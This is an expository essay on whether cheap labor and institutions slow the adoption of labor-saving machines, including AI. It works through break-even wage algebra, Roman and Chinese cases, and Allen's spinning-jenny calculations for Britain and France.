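# Cheap Labor and Existing Institutions as Brakes on Adopting Labor-Saving AI

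## The claim that cheap labor delays machines, and the wage at which a machine pays

Labor-saving technology is any tool, machine or program that produces the same output with less human work. According to an old argument in economic history, societies with cheap labor are slow to adopt it because employers save little by replacing workers who cost little. Historians have used this argument to explain why Rome and imperial China did not mechanize and why Britain did. Economists have applied it to farm machinery, textile mills and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Rival explanations are based on institutions such as slavery, guilds and labor law, which can delay adoption whatever the wage. Low wages and restrictive institutions often occur in the same places, which makes their effects hard to separate.

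The weak form of the argument is that cheap labor leads employers to delay adopting machines that already exist. The strong form is that cheap labor also prevents invention, since few people will spend years on a device that nobody around them would buy. The American economist Harry Jerome (1934) made both claims in *Factors Determining the Rapidity of Mechanization*. He wrote that, other things being equal, high wages "encourage the use of machines and stimulate efforts to perfect them," and that cheap labor does the reverse.

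The weak form of the claim is much older. The early nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, described machinery and labor as in constant competition, and added that machinery "can frequently not be employed until labour rises." He reasoned that as capital and population grow, food becomes more expensive, wages rise with it, and owners of capital put more of their savings into machines. Because food was cheap in America, Ricardo saw less temptation to mechanize there than in England. A century later, Jerome reported a nearly opposite view as common opinion, with observers attributing the wide use of machinery in the United States to high wages and the handwork of China to low ones. The two men shared a principle but disagreed about where it applied, so a test of the claim has to begin with what labor actually cost.

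The strong form of the claim is harder to defend, because scarce labor could also discourage firms from adopting machines. It means fewer workers to operate a new machine and lower profits for the firm that might buy it. The economist Daron Acemoglu granted in 2010 that it seems obvious that inventors would develop the spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, where spinners were scarce and expensive. But he pointed out that in the growth models macroeconomists use most, expensive labor slows technical advance.

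The claim matters to AI forecasters because, if true, it gives poor countries extra time. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* estimated that two-thirds of jobs in the developing world could technically be automated, but added that low wages would make the investment less profitable for firms. Brookings' *Jobs and Automation* (2017) made the same argument about African countries. Yet both publications adjusted their estimates by assuming a time lag in adoption, not by comparing machine costs with local wages. More recently, the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) put 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, against 14.2% in high-income ones. Differences in the type of work could explain much of that gap, regardless of wages, because most people in developing countries do manual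 work that a language model cannot do. It remains unclear how much further delay, if any, forecasters should add for cheap labor in the jobs that AI can do.

### The break-even wage

Jerome thought that "will it pay?" mattered at least as much to a factory owner as whether the machine could do the work. A little algebra answers it. Suppose a machine costs K to buy. The owner gives up interest on that money and the machine wears out, so owning it costs a fraction c of its price each year, or cK. Power, repairs and the like add a running cost of m a year. In return the employer needs L fewer worker-years of labor, which at a yearly wage of w saves wL. The machine pays when the saving exceeds the cost:

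wL > cK + m, or equivalently w > (cK + m) / L

The right-hand side is the break-even wage, the yearly wage above which replacing a worker with this machine lowers costs. "Wage" here means everything the employer pays for a year of work, including payroll taxes and benefits.

A hypothetical machine costs $20,000 to buy and $1,000 a year to run, and it saves half a worker-year of labor annually. With c at 20%, the machine costs $4,000 plus $1,000, or $5,000 a year, and dividing that by 0.5 gives a break-even wage of $10,000. An employer who pays $30,000 a year saves $15,000 in wages and comes out $10,000 ahead, while one who pays $3,000 saves $1,500 and loses $3,500. The first should buy the machine and the second should not, even if they know the machine equally well and are equally good managers.

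The machine's price would have to fall to $2,500, an eighth of the original, for it to break even at a wage of $3,000. Even a free machine would lose money at a wage below $2,000, because its running costs would exceed the saving. This limit matters for AI rented by the month, where K can be small and m is most of the bill.

The cost of credit also has a large effect on the break-even wage. Where interest is high enough to bring c to 40%, the same machine costs $9,000 a year and the break-even wage rises to $18,000. Low wages and expensive credit therefore both discourage a poor country from adopting the machine, and an observer who looks only at wages will attribute the effect of both to wages. The United States had the opposite combination in the 1920s. Jerome cited figures showing that wages rose 22% from 1922 to 1929 while the prices of goods used in capital equipment fell 3%. There was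 also plenty of money to borrow at low rates, and he judged the conditions unusually good for mechanizing.

Idle time raises the break-even wage, much as expensive credit does. An employer can dismiss workers in a slack season but must keep paying interest on a machine. The manager of a summer resort hotel told Jerome that with a nine-week season he had to watch capital charges closely and used very little machinery. If the hypothetical machine runs for only half the year, it saves a quarter of a worker-year. Interest and depreciation stay at $4,000 and running costs fall to $500, so the break-even wage is again $18,000.

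Joseph Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2006) derives a similar condition in a model of a whole economy. A producer mechanizes a task when the extra capital the machine requires, per unit of labor saved, is no greater than the wage divided by the cost of capital. Adoption therefore depends on the wage relative to the price of capital, energy or computing. Each task that producers mechanize raises wages in the remaining tasks, which makes the next machine worth buying, but an economy whose productivity is too low may never start mechanizing. Zeira's earlier model, in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), led to a similar conclusion about existing technology, that only countries with high productivity adopt such machines and that this widens the gap with other countries. The 2006 model also yields the strong form of the claim, but its basic version builds in that result by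 assuming that invention costs nothing and that a machine appears as soon as there is demand for it.

Workers build machines, so K also depends on wages. Ricardo avoided this complication by assuming that whatever raises wages does not raise the value of machines. Jerome gave the example of a machine that costs $100 a day to own and run, the same as the unskilled laborers it could replace. Of the $100, $60 is ultimately payment for labor, and a quarter of that goes to unskilled workers. If all wages rise 10%, the machine costs $106 and the laborers $110. If skilled wages rise only 6.7% and unskilled wages 20%, the machine still costs $106 but the laborers cost $120.

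By the same reasoning, cheap labor would not delay machines at all if a machine's whole cost consisted of wages that moved in step with the wages it saved, because the wage level would cancel out of the comparison. For real machines, wages are much less than the whole cost. Jerome put labor at about 25% of a machine's sale price, counting only labor in the factory that made it, and at about 50% counting the labor in marketing, materials and equipment too. An employer in a poor country who imports a machine also pays for that labor at the builder's wages, not local ones, so low local wages do little to reduce K.

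### Four distinctions

Low-wage labor can be expensive if workers produce little. Unit labor cost is the wage divided by output per worker. A worker who earns $3,000 a year and makes 1,000 shirts costs $3 a shirt, while one who earns $30,000 and makes 15,000 costs $2. The formula accounts for this difference through L, the number of local workers the machine replaces. If local workers produce half as much as those in the example above, the same machine saves a full worker-year and the break-even wage drops from $10,000 to $5,000. Comparing wages across countries without comparing output per worker therefore tends to overstate how much low wages delay machines where productivity is low.

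A technology can be invented in one country and adopted in another, and Karl Marx explained why in *Capital Volume One*. A machine saves labor for society if building it takes less labor than it displaces. The capitalist applies a stricter test. He pays wages and not the full value of the labor, so he compares the machine's price with the wages it replaces. The difference between that price and those wages can vary from country to country even when the amount of labor saved does not. Marx wrote that Englishmen were inventing machines that only North Americans used, and that the English had no use for an American stone-breaking machine because the "wretch" who broke stones by hand earned so little. These examples support the weak form of the claim. They count against a simple version of the strong form, in which low wages at home are enough to stop invention, because an inventor can work for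 customers abroad and a low-wage country can import what it had no reason to invent. The idea that expensive labor leads to invention, whose best-known modern statements came from John Hicks in 1932 and H. J. Habakkuk in 1962, needs separate evidence.

A machine can also pay without replacing any workers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI may cut the time a task takes or improve the result, and a small business may use it to design a website or run advertising that it could never have hired a specialist to do. If q is the yearly value of this extra output or quality, the machine pays when wL + q exceeds cK + m, and the break-even wage falls to (cK + m − q) / L. With q at $4,000, the hypothetical machine pays at any wage above $2,000, so the employer with $3,000 workers should buy it after all. If q is $5,000 or more, the machine pays at any wage. Cheap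 labor therefore slows the adoption of technology that replaces workers much more than technology that people buy for the extra output or quality.

The same distinction applies within a single job. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modeled firms that choose how much of a task to automate, using American data on work that computer vision could do. For a firm acting alone, automation was worth its cost for only about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks, and most of the saving came from systems that did part of a task and left the rest to a person. AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, can therefore far exceed the share where replacing workers is profitable, even at American wages.

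A price brake operates when the wage is below the break-even wage, so the employer declines to buy the machine. An institutional brake stops the purchase of a machine that would otherwise be profitable, or changes who gains from it. Suppose the employer with $30,000 workers has signed a contract that rules out dismissals and has no other work for the person the machine replaces. The machine still costs $5,000 a year but no longer reduces the wage bill, so the employer would lose money by buying it. In a 1981 comparison of cotton spinning in Britain and the United States, William Lazonick argued that relations between employers and workers jointly shaped wages, productivity and the choice of machine, and that the standard theory of how firms choose techniques neglects these relations.

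Lazonick's point makes the boundary less clear than the definition suggests, because institutions also help to set the wage. Institutions can also push employers toward machines. Marx described English woollen mills where the Factory Acts limited children's hours, so employers had to hire two sets of children for one day's work. Parents would not accept less pay for the half-day children, which raised the cost of labor, and some mills replaced the children with machinery. In his account, mine owners turned to machines only after Parliament removed a source of cheap labor by banning women and young children from working in the mines.

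### What would count against the claim

Evidence that machines spread where labor is cheap, or stay unused where it is expensive, would count against the claim. Jerome found both patterns in cotton weaving. In 1929, 80% of the plain cotton looms in the low-wage American South were automatic, against 59% in New England, where wages were higher. Jerome's explanation was that Southern mills were newer, while mill executives told him they were keeping old looms because replacing them before they wore out would take too much capital. An owner has already paid for the old loom, so replacing it early saves money only if the full cost of the new loom, including its purchase price, is less than the running costs of the old one.

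That is a reasonable account, but there is also evidence on the other side from the same region. Jerome reported that most southern blast furnaces went on casting iron in sand by hand because labor there was too cheap to justify the machine used elsewhere. Still, defenders of a claim that holds "other things being equal" can explain away any observation if they may choose the other things afterward. The remedy is to calculate the break-even wage first. Adoption at a wage well below it is then evidence against the claim, unless gains in output or quality make up the difference. So is disuse at a wage well above it, provided that the firm could finance the machine and had the power, skills and other complementary inputs the machine needed.

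The best tests of whether cheap labor delays machines are machines that should pay at a high wage but not at a low one. Many cases don't test this because the break-even wage is below every wage on offer. Marx gives the cost of a steam plough as threepence for an hour's work that would take 66 men and cost 15 shillings, or 180 pence, in wages. At those prices, wages could fall by more than nine-tenths and the plough would still be cheaper. Jerome noted that even very low wages had not kept machinery out of Asia, and cited American exports of machines to Japan. Chatbots may be a present-day case, since they cost so little that they can pay at almost any wage. In the World Bank's 2026 survey, 21% of Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand were adopting AI in some form, mostly chatbots on mobile phones.

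## Rome and imperial China: known machines in societies with cheap labor

Writers who think that cheap labor holds back machines often start with Rome. An engineer in the Roman Empire described a ball spun by steam some sixteen centuries before anyone built a useful steam engine, and slaves did much of the empire's work. The Chinese equivalent is a water-powered spinning machine that existed by the early fourteenth century but was forgotten by the seventeenth. Each example supports the claim only if higher wages would have made the machine profitable, which they almost certainly would not have done for the Roman one.

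### Hero's steam-driven sphere

Hero of Alexandria was a Greek engineer who lived in Roman Egypt. Linda Hall Library's *Hero of Alexandria* (2025) places him most likely in the first or second century AD. His device, now usually called the aeolipile, is a hollow ball mounted above a covered cauldron of water. A bent tube carries steam through the lid into the ball and serves as one of the ball's two pivots. Two short nozzles on the ball bend in opposite directions. When a fire heats the cauldron, steam shoots out of the nozzles and spins the ball the other way, much as escaping air drives a toy balloon.

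The ball in Heron's steam engine turns fast but with little force. J. G. Landels, a historian of ancient engineering, built a model that reached about 1,500 revolutions a minute, and he concluded that the design was almost certainly not a practical source of power. The classicist Paul Keyser listed the reasons in *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"*. The joint where the tube enters the ball rubs if it is tight and leaks if it is loose. The ball is too light to hold a steady speed when the load changes, and it spins too fast for simple gears to slow it to a useful speed. A cylinder would have been easier to make and to attach gears to.

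Keyser doubted that so good a mechanic would have made all these mistakes by accident. Hero knew about paddle wheels, and a jet of steam aimed at one would have worked better. Keyser thought Hero designed the device to refute Aristotle's claim that nothing can move without something outside it to push against, not to serve as an engine. This is a guess, since Hero never stated a purpose, but the design has the same faults whatever he intended.

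Bret Devereaux's *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* compares the aeolipile with the first steam engine that did useful work on a large scale, which Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712. In Newcomen's engine, steam fills a cylinder beneath a piston. A spray of cold water condenses the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushes the piston down. The engine needs valves and a large, strong cylinder in which the piston can move without letting much air past. European metalworkers had spent three centuries learning to make good cylinders because their rulers wanted cannon, but Roman smiths had no such practice. Devereaux thinks they could not have built a Newcomen engine from plans without developing new techniques or casting every part in bronze.

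The Romans would also have had trouble fueling the engine. It used so much fuel that, in Devereaux's account, it made sense only at a coal mine that needed draining, where coal cost next to nothing. This is a little too strict, since Cornish tin and copper mines later bought Newcomen engines and shipped coal in at considerable expense. The Romans ruled Britain's coalfields for more than three centuries, but they mostly burned wood and charcoal, and the deep mines they drained in Spain produced metal, not coal. Hauling fuel from far away would have made the engine's running cost, the m in the break-even formula, very high, and putting more men or animals on the pumps would usually have been cheaper.

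Devereaux worked backward from Britain, the only country where an industrial revolution began independently, and he admits that another route may have been possible. An essay in Reaction, drawing on the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, similarly argues that without repeated experiments nobody can estimate precisely how much any single factor mattered. Still, the aeolipile is a poor test of whether cheap labor delays the adoption of machines. It could not do a worker's job, so even very high wages would not have made it worth buying.

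### The slavery argument, step by step

The usual argument is that Rome had plenty of slaves, which made labor cheap and machines unprofitable, so nobody developed them. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, an article on ancient automata, attributes versions of this argument to the historians Jean-Pierre Vernant, Moses Finley and Marc Bloch. People sometimes support it with Aristotle's remark that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, but he was imagining machines that could replace slaves, not claiming that slavery discouraged the development of machines.

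*The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, by the economist Peter Temin (2001), repeats the conventional estimates that slaves made up a third of Italy's six million people and as many as half of the million who lived in the city of Rome. In Egypt, surviving census returns suggest that only about 10% of people were slaves. Two-thirds of those slaves were women, so Temin inferred that most worked in households rather than fields. All of these figures are rough, but the Egyptian one counts against slavery as the explanation for why Hero's sphere was not developed further, since Hero lived in Egypt.

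A slave's labor was not necessarily cheap. The owner had to buy the slave, and then feed, clothe and house him. The slave's annual cost was this upkeep plus the interest lost on his price and an allowance for the risk that he would die or escape. That total takes the place of the wage in the break-even comparison. Suppose a slave costs 2,000 coins, lost interest and risk come to 15% of that price each year, and upkeep is 200 coins a year. He then costs his owner 300 plus 200, or 500 coins a year, and a machine that replaces him pays if its break-even wage is below 500. An owner who inherited the slave faces nearly the same annual cost, because he could sell the slave for 2,000 coins.

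If a successful war flooded the market with captives and the price fell to 1,000, the yearly cost of a slave would drop to 350, and a machine with a break-even wage of 400 would no longer save money. So abundance matters, but less than the argument implies, because owners must pay for upkeep however low the price falls. And if slaves were much cheaper than hired workers who did the same job, employers would bid up the price of slaves.

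Slavery probably discouraged machines most in the slack season. An owner had to feed his slaves all winter whether or not they worked, so having them grind grain or spin then cost him almost nothing extra. He paid hired harvesters only until the harvest was in. Temin notes that Roman estates hired free workers for the busiest weeks, which suggests that landowners understood this difference in cost.

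Temin argues more broadly that Rome had a functioning labor market that included slaves. Many urban slaves could keep earnings in a fund called a *peculium* and eventually buy their freedom. One demographic study he cites assumed that owners freed 10% of slaves every five years from the age of 25. Such rewards are also labor costs, much like a deferred wage. Free workers' wages in Egypt appear to have doubled after the plague of 165–175, as expected when labor suddenly becomes scarce, although the real increase was smaller if prices also rose.

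Finley held nearly the opposite view, that free hired labor in early societies was "spasmodic, casual, marginal." Temin's evidence is better for towns than for the countryside, and he concedes that unskilled rural slaves may have lived under something close to American slavery. He also thinks pay for similar work may have varied two- or threefold between regions, as it did in eighteenth-century Europe. Differences that large would allow a good test of the price brake, since a machine with a break-even wage within that range should have spread only in the high-wage regions, but the surviving wage records are too sparse to run it.

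The argument that cheap labor made machines unprofitable has another weakness, because a machine can make a slave more productive without replacing him. Keyser points out that slaves in Spanish mines raised more water by treading water wheels, and that the cotton gin increased the output of slaves in the American South. In both cases the owner kept the gain. Tracey Rihll (2021), in *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, argues that slavery could even advance technology, because it moved people with different technical skills across borders and because the prospect of freedom gave skilled slaves a reason to improve their work. Her argument applies to workshops and services. A field hand who worked under threat of a beating had much less reason to improve anything.

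### Vespasian and the columns

In the best-known Roman story about a labor-saving device, an emperor turns it down to keep the free poor in work. Suetonius tells the story in *The Life of Vespasian*, written around AD 120. An engineer promised to move some heavy columns to the Capitol, a hill in the center of Rome, at small expense. Vespasian, emperor from 69 to 79, paid him a handsome reward for the invention but refused to use it, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons."

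At face value, this is evidence against the price brake. The engineer at least expected the device to cost less than the workers, but the emperor turned it down to protect jobs. His decision was an institutional brake. The workers were presumably free people who needed the wages, which fits Temin's view of who worked on public buildings. If slaves had made hauling almost costless, the device would have saved little money.

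But this is only an anecdote, which Suetonius wrote down about forty years after Vespasian died, in a chapter on the emperor's generosity to teachers, poets and artists. He did not describe the device, and Vespasian never used it, so nobody knows whether it would have saved money. Such machines could fail. In *On Architecture*, Vitruvius described how a contractor named Paconius built fifteen-foot wheels around the ends of a huge stone pedestal to haul it from the quarry, but the machine kept veering off course and Paconius went bankrupt. Vespasian's decision is also weak evidence about private employers, because an emperor could ignore costs that a baker or a mine operator could not.

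The story doesn't show that Romans disliked machinery for moving heavy stone, either. Vitruvius also described a much older device, a timber frame with iron pivots that let builders roll column shafts from the quarry to the temple of Diana at Ephesus. Vespasian rewarded his engineer, which would have encouraged other inventors to come forward.

### Did Roman technology stagnate?

Finley made the standard case that ancient technology stagnated in *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (1965). In a 1982 essay in the London Review of Books, Jon Elster read him as attributing the lack of progress to the attitudes of the wealthy rather than to a lack of skill or capital, though people often group Finley with those who blame cheap slaves. In *The Ancient Economy*, Finley wrote that productivity and even efficiency "have not been significant goals since the beginning of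 time."

This is a different theory from the price brake. If rich Romans did not care much about efficiency, doubling the cost of labor might not have made them look for savings. Slavery could still have mattered by shaping those attitudes. *Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World*, a 2015 blog post, reproduces a passage in which Finley cited a Louisville merchant who told Alexis de Tocqueville in 1831 that slavery deprived the South of "the energy and spirit of enterprise." Finley added that ancient slavery worked in a different context.

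Elster also caught Finley in a contradiction. In a later essay, Finley asked what scope there was for technical growth before anyone had machines powered by something other than muscle. In the next sentence he mentioned the water-mill, which is such a machine.

The water-mill has since become the main evidence against Finley. Kevin Greene's *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world* (2000) reconsidered Finley's case and rejected his pessimism. Andrew Wilson's *Machines, power and the ancient economy* (2002) argued that water power was already widely used by the first century AD, in mining as well as milling, and had an important effect on the economy. By the time Miko Flohr's *Innovation and invention* (2021) summarized the field for the *Oxford Classical Dictionary*, historians had been moving away from the idea of stagnation for about forty years.

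The slavery argument depends partly on when water-mills spread. Bloch argued in 1935 that they became common only as slavery declined, at the end of antiquity and in the early Middle Ages. This fits the argument, since owners would turn to machines when slaves ran short. Wilson dates the spread earlier, which puts many of the mills in the centuries when Roman slavery was at its height. Grinding grain was a typical job for slaves, and Wilson writes in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world* that the water-mill greatly raised output per person. If he is right about the date, Romans were replacing slave labor with machines when they had plenty of slaves. The largest known site, at Barbegal in southern Gaul, had sixteen water wheels.

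Mining is a less direct test. According to Flohr, Roman operators used water-lifting wheels and screws to drain underground mines, and on the surface they released large volumes of water to wash away soil and expose the ore. They built long aqueducts to supply the water. These methods saved digging, but they also opened up deposits that earlier miners could not reach or work at a profit, and the extra ore could have justified the machinery even if labor had been almost free. Wilson dates the end of large-scale hydraulic mining to the third century, not long after the plague had made labor scarcer. More expensive labor should have encouraged this kind of mining, but mines in Spain may not have faced the same wages as farms in Egypt, and the third century was also a time of civil war and invasion.

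Roman farmers in Gaul had a harvesting machine. Pliny the Elder and a later writer on farming, Palladius, described a wheeled box with teeth along its front edge, which an animal pushed through the standing grain so that the ears broke off and fell in. The machine saved labor, but there is little sign of it outside northern Gaul. Cheap labor elsewhere may be one reason. Palladius recommended the machine for flat land where the farmer did not need the straw, so terrain and the need for straw may also have limited its use.

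Finley's critics have not shown that Romans mechanized most of their work. Flohr reports little change in farm tools and no fundamental change in spinning or weaving, and says that apart from water power, innovation in manufacturing mostly improved the quality of goods rather than the quantity. One would expect this pattern if employers had little reason to save labor. But some innovations did save labor, such as concrete, which spared builders from cutting stones to precise shapes.

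Spinning is the most striking gap in Roman labor-saving technology. Devereaux estimates that it took 80% or more of the working time needed to turn fiber into cloth, and Romans did all of it with a hand-held spindle. A spinning wheel would have saved an enormous amount of work, but Romans had never seen one, so they had no chance to reject it. We cannot tell from the Roman evidence whether cheap labor kept them from inventing it, as the strong form of the claim would hold.

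Taco Terpstra's *Roman technological progress in comparative context* (2020) compares Rome with medieval Europe and imperial China, which is a harder standard than asking whether Roman technology changed at all. Medieval Europeans used spinning wheels, mechanical clocks and many windmills. The Chinese had printing, the compass and large amounts of cast iron. Cheap or bound labor alone cannot explain why Rome lacked these things, since many medieval European workers were serfs and Chinese labor was hardly expensive.

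### China and the high-level equilibrium trap

China is a better example of cheap labor as a brake, because a labor-saving machine existed there and then disappeared. Wang Zhen's 1313 treatise on farming describes a 32-spindle hemp-spinning machine that an animal or a water wheel could drive. Europeans had nothing comparable for spinning plant fibers until the eighteenth century. By the seventeenth century the Chinese machine had fallen out of use, and people were spinning by hand.

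The historian Mark Elvin offered an explanation in a 1972 essay and then in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973). He called it the high-level equilibrium trap. Chinese farming was already very productive by premodern standards, and population grew until farmers had taken up nearly all the good land. After that, each additional worker added less to the harvest. If N people produce Q(N) and each needs s to survive, the surplus is

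Q(N) − sN

and it shrinks as N grows, because output rises more slowly than the number of mouths. Suppose 10 million people produce 15 million units of grain and need one unit each. The surplus is 5 million. If the population doubles and output rises only to 21 million, the surplus falls to 1 million, and output per person falls from 1.5 units to 1.05.

Three conditions then discouraged the use of machines. Wages were low because workers were plentiful, capital was scarce because the surplus was small, and wood, metal and other materials were expensive because people had used the land for food. In the break-even formula, w is low while c and K are high. Elvin added that China's markets worked too well to create pressure for invention. When one region ran short of cloth or grain, merchants could bring it in cheaply by canal, which was quicker and safer than designing a new machine. The trap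 is "high-level" because the economy was efficient, and Elvin thought that only modern technology from outside could break the trap.

The argument fits the history of the hemp machine less well than it fits the formula. Hemp fibers are long, and the machine only had to twist them. Cotton fibers are short, so a spinner must also draw them out evenly, which the hemp machine could not do. Cotton yielded much more fiber per acre, and as farmers switched to it, the machine lost most of its raw material. This would have happened even if wages had been high. Elvin could reply that expensive labor would have pushed someone to redesign the machine for cotton, but that reply depends on the strong form of the claim.

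The dates are also a problem for this explanation. Elvin thought that Chinese farmers had run out of new land by about the seventeenth century, but the hemp machine was already out of use by then. War and epidemics had reduced the population in the fourteenth century, which should have made labor scarcer. The trap may explain why nobody mechanized cotton spinning in the eighteenth century, but it does not easily explain why people stopped using the hemp machine several generations earlier.

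Other critics doubted that China lacked capital. The economists Carl Riskin and Victor Lippit argued in the 1970s that landlords, moneylenders and officials collected a large surplus and spent little of it on production. If so, the obstacle was who controlled the money, which is closer to an institutional brake. Elvin himself thought institutions mattered. Many peasants were serfs when the hemp machine was in use, and he suggested that estate owners may have supervised its development. Cotton spinning later moved into the homes of free peasants who had little money for equipment. The machine thus appeared under bound labor and vanished as workers became freer, which is nearly the reverse of the slavery argument about Rome.

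Historians also disagree about how cheap Chinese labor was. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that people in the Yangzi delta, the center of the cotton industry, lived about as well as the English until late in the eighteenth century. In a 2011 comparison of wages and prices, Robert Allen and colleagues found that laborers in Chinese cities had earned about as much in real terms as those in the poorer parts of Europe, and much less than those in London.

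City wages may be the wrong figure for spinning, because women, children and old people did much of it at home. The historian Philip Huang argued that this work paid less than a person needed to live on. A family had to feed its daughters whether they spun or not, much as a Roman owner had to feed his slaves in winter, so even a tiny income from yarn was worth having. A merchant who bought a spinning machine would have had to undercut people willing to work for less than the cost of their food, so the machine would have had to break even at a very low wage. Pomeranz disputes Huang's account of the delta, but if Huang is right, his account is the strongest evidence for a price brake in either empire.

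Cheap labor probably discouraged the mechanization of cotton spinning in late imperial China, but China also lacked a machine that could spin cotton, and no historian has been able to compare the price of such a machine with what it would have saved. In Rome, the main obstacle was missing technology. Roman inventors never produced a working steam engine or a spinning wheel, so employers had no chance to reject either one. Romans did adopt the water-mill, which was a good machine, even though they had slaves.

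## High wages as an explanation of the British Industrial Revolution

For eighteenth-century Britain, unlike Rome or imperial China, historians can compare the price of a labor-saving machine with the wages it saved. James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, invented the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s, and surviving records give at least a rough idea of what a jenny cost and what spinners earned. The economic historian Robert Allen has used these records to argue that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain because labor there was expensive.

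Historians call Allen's argument the high-wage hypothesis. He holds that by the eighteenth century, British wages were unusually high compared with the price of capital and energy. The new machines saved labor but needed more capital, and steam engines also burned a great deal of coal, so the machines were profitable in Britain but almost nowhere else. Because nobody would pay to develop a machine that nobody would use, inventing them was also worthwhile only in Britain. Later engineers improved the machines until they were profitable in countries with lower wages too. The hypothesis therefore includes both the weak form of the cheap-labor claim, about adoption, and the strong form, about invention.

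The high-wage hypothesis is about relative prices, so Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, divided a building laborer's wage by the yearly cost of capital goods. He calculated that cost as the price of the goods multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and 5% for wear. The ratio was about the same in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages. After 1600 it rose in England and fell in France, and by the eighteenth century it was as much as two and a half times higher in England. His one observation for India, from Pune in 1819, was lower than the French ratio in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

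British workers also lived better than most. According to *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen 2013), a London building laborer between 1700 and 1760 earned about three times what a family needed for bare subsistence, while one in northern Italy earned just enough. Laborers elsewhere in southern England earned twice subsistence, and those in the north earned only one and a half times. The cotton industry mechanized in the north, where English wages were lowest.

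### What a jenny cost and what it saved

A woman at a spinning wheel drew out a loose strand of cotton with one hand, let the turning spindle twist it, and wound the yarn onto the spindle. On a jenny, one wheel turned a row of spindles, and a sliding bar with clamps drew out all the strands together. The first jennies had 12 spindles, but 24 soon became standard for home use. A spinning wheel rarely cost more than a shilling and a 24-spindle jenny cost about 70 shillings, so equipping a spinner with a jenny cost some seventy times as much.

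By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 spinning jennies. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all of them in factories that received state aid. The French knew about the machine. John Holker, an English exile who inspected manufactures for the French government, sent his son to Lancashire in 1771 to get one. Officials promoted copies of it, but women who spun at home did not buy them.

To explain the difference, Allen treated the jenny as an investment by a woman who spun at home for part of the day. The rate of return r is the one that solves

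J = Σ (wΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, summed over the years t = 1, 2, …, n

where J is the price of the jenny, w the spinner's daily wage, ΔL the number of days of work the jenny saves in a year, m the yearly cost of maintenance and n the number of years the machine lasts. The days saved are

ΔL = YD(1 − 1/P)

where Y is the number of days a year on which she spins, D the fraction of a full day that she spends on it, and P her output per hour on a jenny divided by her output on a wheel. This is the same comparison as the one behind the break-even wage, except that Allen solved for the return instead of the wage.

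In Allen's central case, the spinner works 250 days a year for 40% of each day, the equivalent of 100 full days. The jenny triples her output per hour, so the same yarn takes her 33 days, saving 67. The jenny lasts ten years, and maintenance costs 10% of its price each year. The other inputs differ between England and France. A shilling was 12 pence, and a livre was 20 sous.

| | England | France |
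|---|---|---|
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Full-time spinner's daily wage | 6¼ pence | 9 sous |
| Price of the jenny in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Wages saved per year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Maintenance per year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments returned about 15%, so the jenny was a good purchase in England and a bad one in France. When Allen varied the jenny's effect on output from double to quadruple and the time worked from 30% to 50% of a full day, the return ranged from 12% to 59% in England and from −22% to 15% in France. For India, he calculated a return of −5.2% in the central case and 7.3% at best. He warned that the Indian figures were conjectures because he had no Indian price for a jenny and no wages for Indian women.

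The European inputs are rough too. Allen found prices only for workshop jennies with 60 to 80 spindles and halved them. He based his figures for the jenny's lifespan and maintenance partly on the Ambar Charkha, a hand-operated spinning machine that Indian planners promoted in the 1950s. The wages come from Arthur Young, an English writer on farming who collected them in both countries in the late 1780s. Machines may already have been lowering English spinners' pay by then, which would bias Allen's estimate of the English return downward.

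The price of the jenny explains more of the difference between the countries than the wage does. At Young's exchange rate of two sous to the penny, French spinners earned 28% less than English ones, but a French jenny cost two-thirds more. If a Frenchwoman could have bought a jenny at the English price, her return would have been about 22%, well above 15%. If she had earned English wages but paid the French price, it would have been just under 15%.

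The break-even wage gives the same result. For a spinner who wanted a 15% return, a jenny was worth buying if the daily wage exceeded about 7½ sous at the machine's English price, or about 12½ sous at its French price. The French wage was 9 sous, so by Allen's figures French labor was expensive enough to justify a jenny at the English price but not at the French price. This fits his hypothesis, which concerns the wage relative to the price of capital, but not the simpler claim that France failed to mechanize because its wages were low.

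### Whether a spinner with a jenny would work less

Allen's central case assumes that a woman buys a machine that triples her output and then spins no more yarn than before. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, found this implausible because the jenny would sit idle for 332 days a year. Allen himself wrote that women bought jennies to increase their earnings, and a woman who did not want to spin more could have rented hers out.

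They repeated the calculation with his data but kept the spinner's working time at 100 days and let output rise. The central estimate of the return rose to 139% in England and 54% in France. The French return fell below 15% only when the jenny merely doubled output and the spinner worked 30% of the day. They concluded that the jenny would have been profitable in both countries and that relative prices could not explain why only the English adopted it.

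In 2011, Allen defended his assumption by arguing that spinners probably had a target level of consumption and worked only as long as they needed to reach it. This is hard to reconcile with the historian Jan de Vries's evidence that households in this period were working longer to buy new consumer goods. In *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), Allen conceded that constant working time was more realistic, and said that the jenny was still profitable in England but not in France once he counted the other steps in making yarn.

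Those steps matter because the jenny sped up only the spinning. Allen estimates that a pound of coarse cotton yarn took one day to spin and slightly more than a day to clean, card (comb into a loose strand) and reel. A jenny that tripled spinning speed would cut the total from 2.07 days to 1.4, so a woman who did everything herself would produce 48% more yarn rather than 200% more. At the wages and prices in the table, her return on the machine would be about 22% in England, but in France she would never recover its cost.

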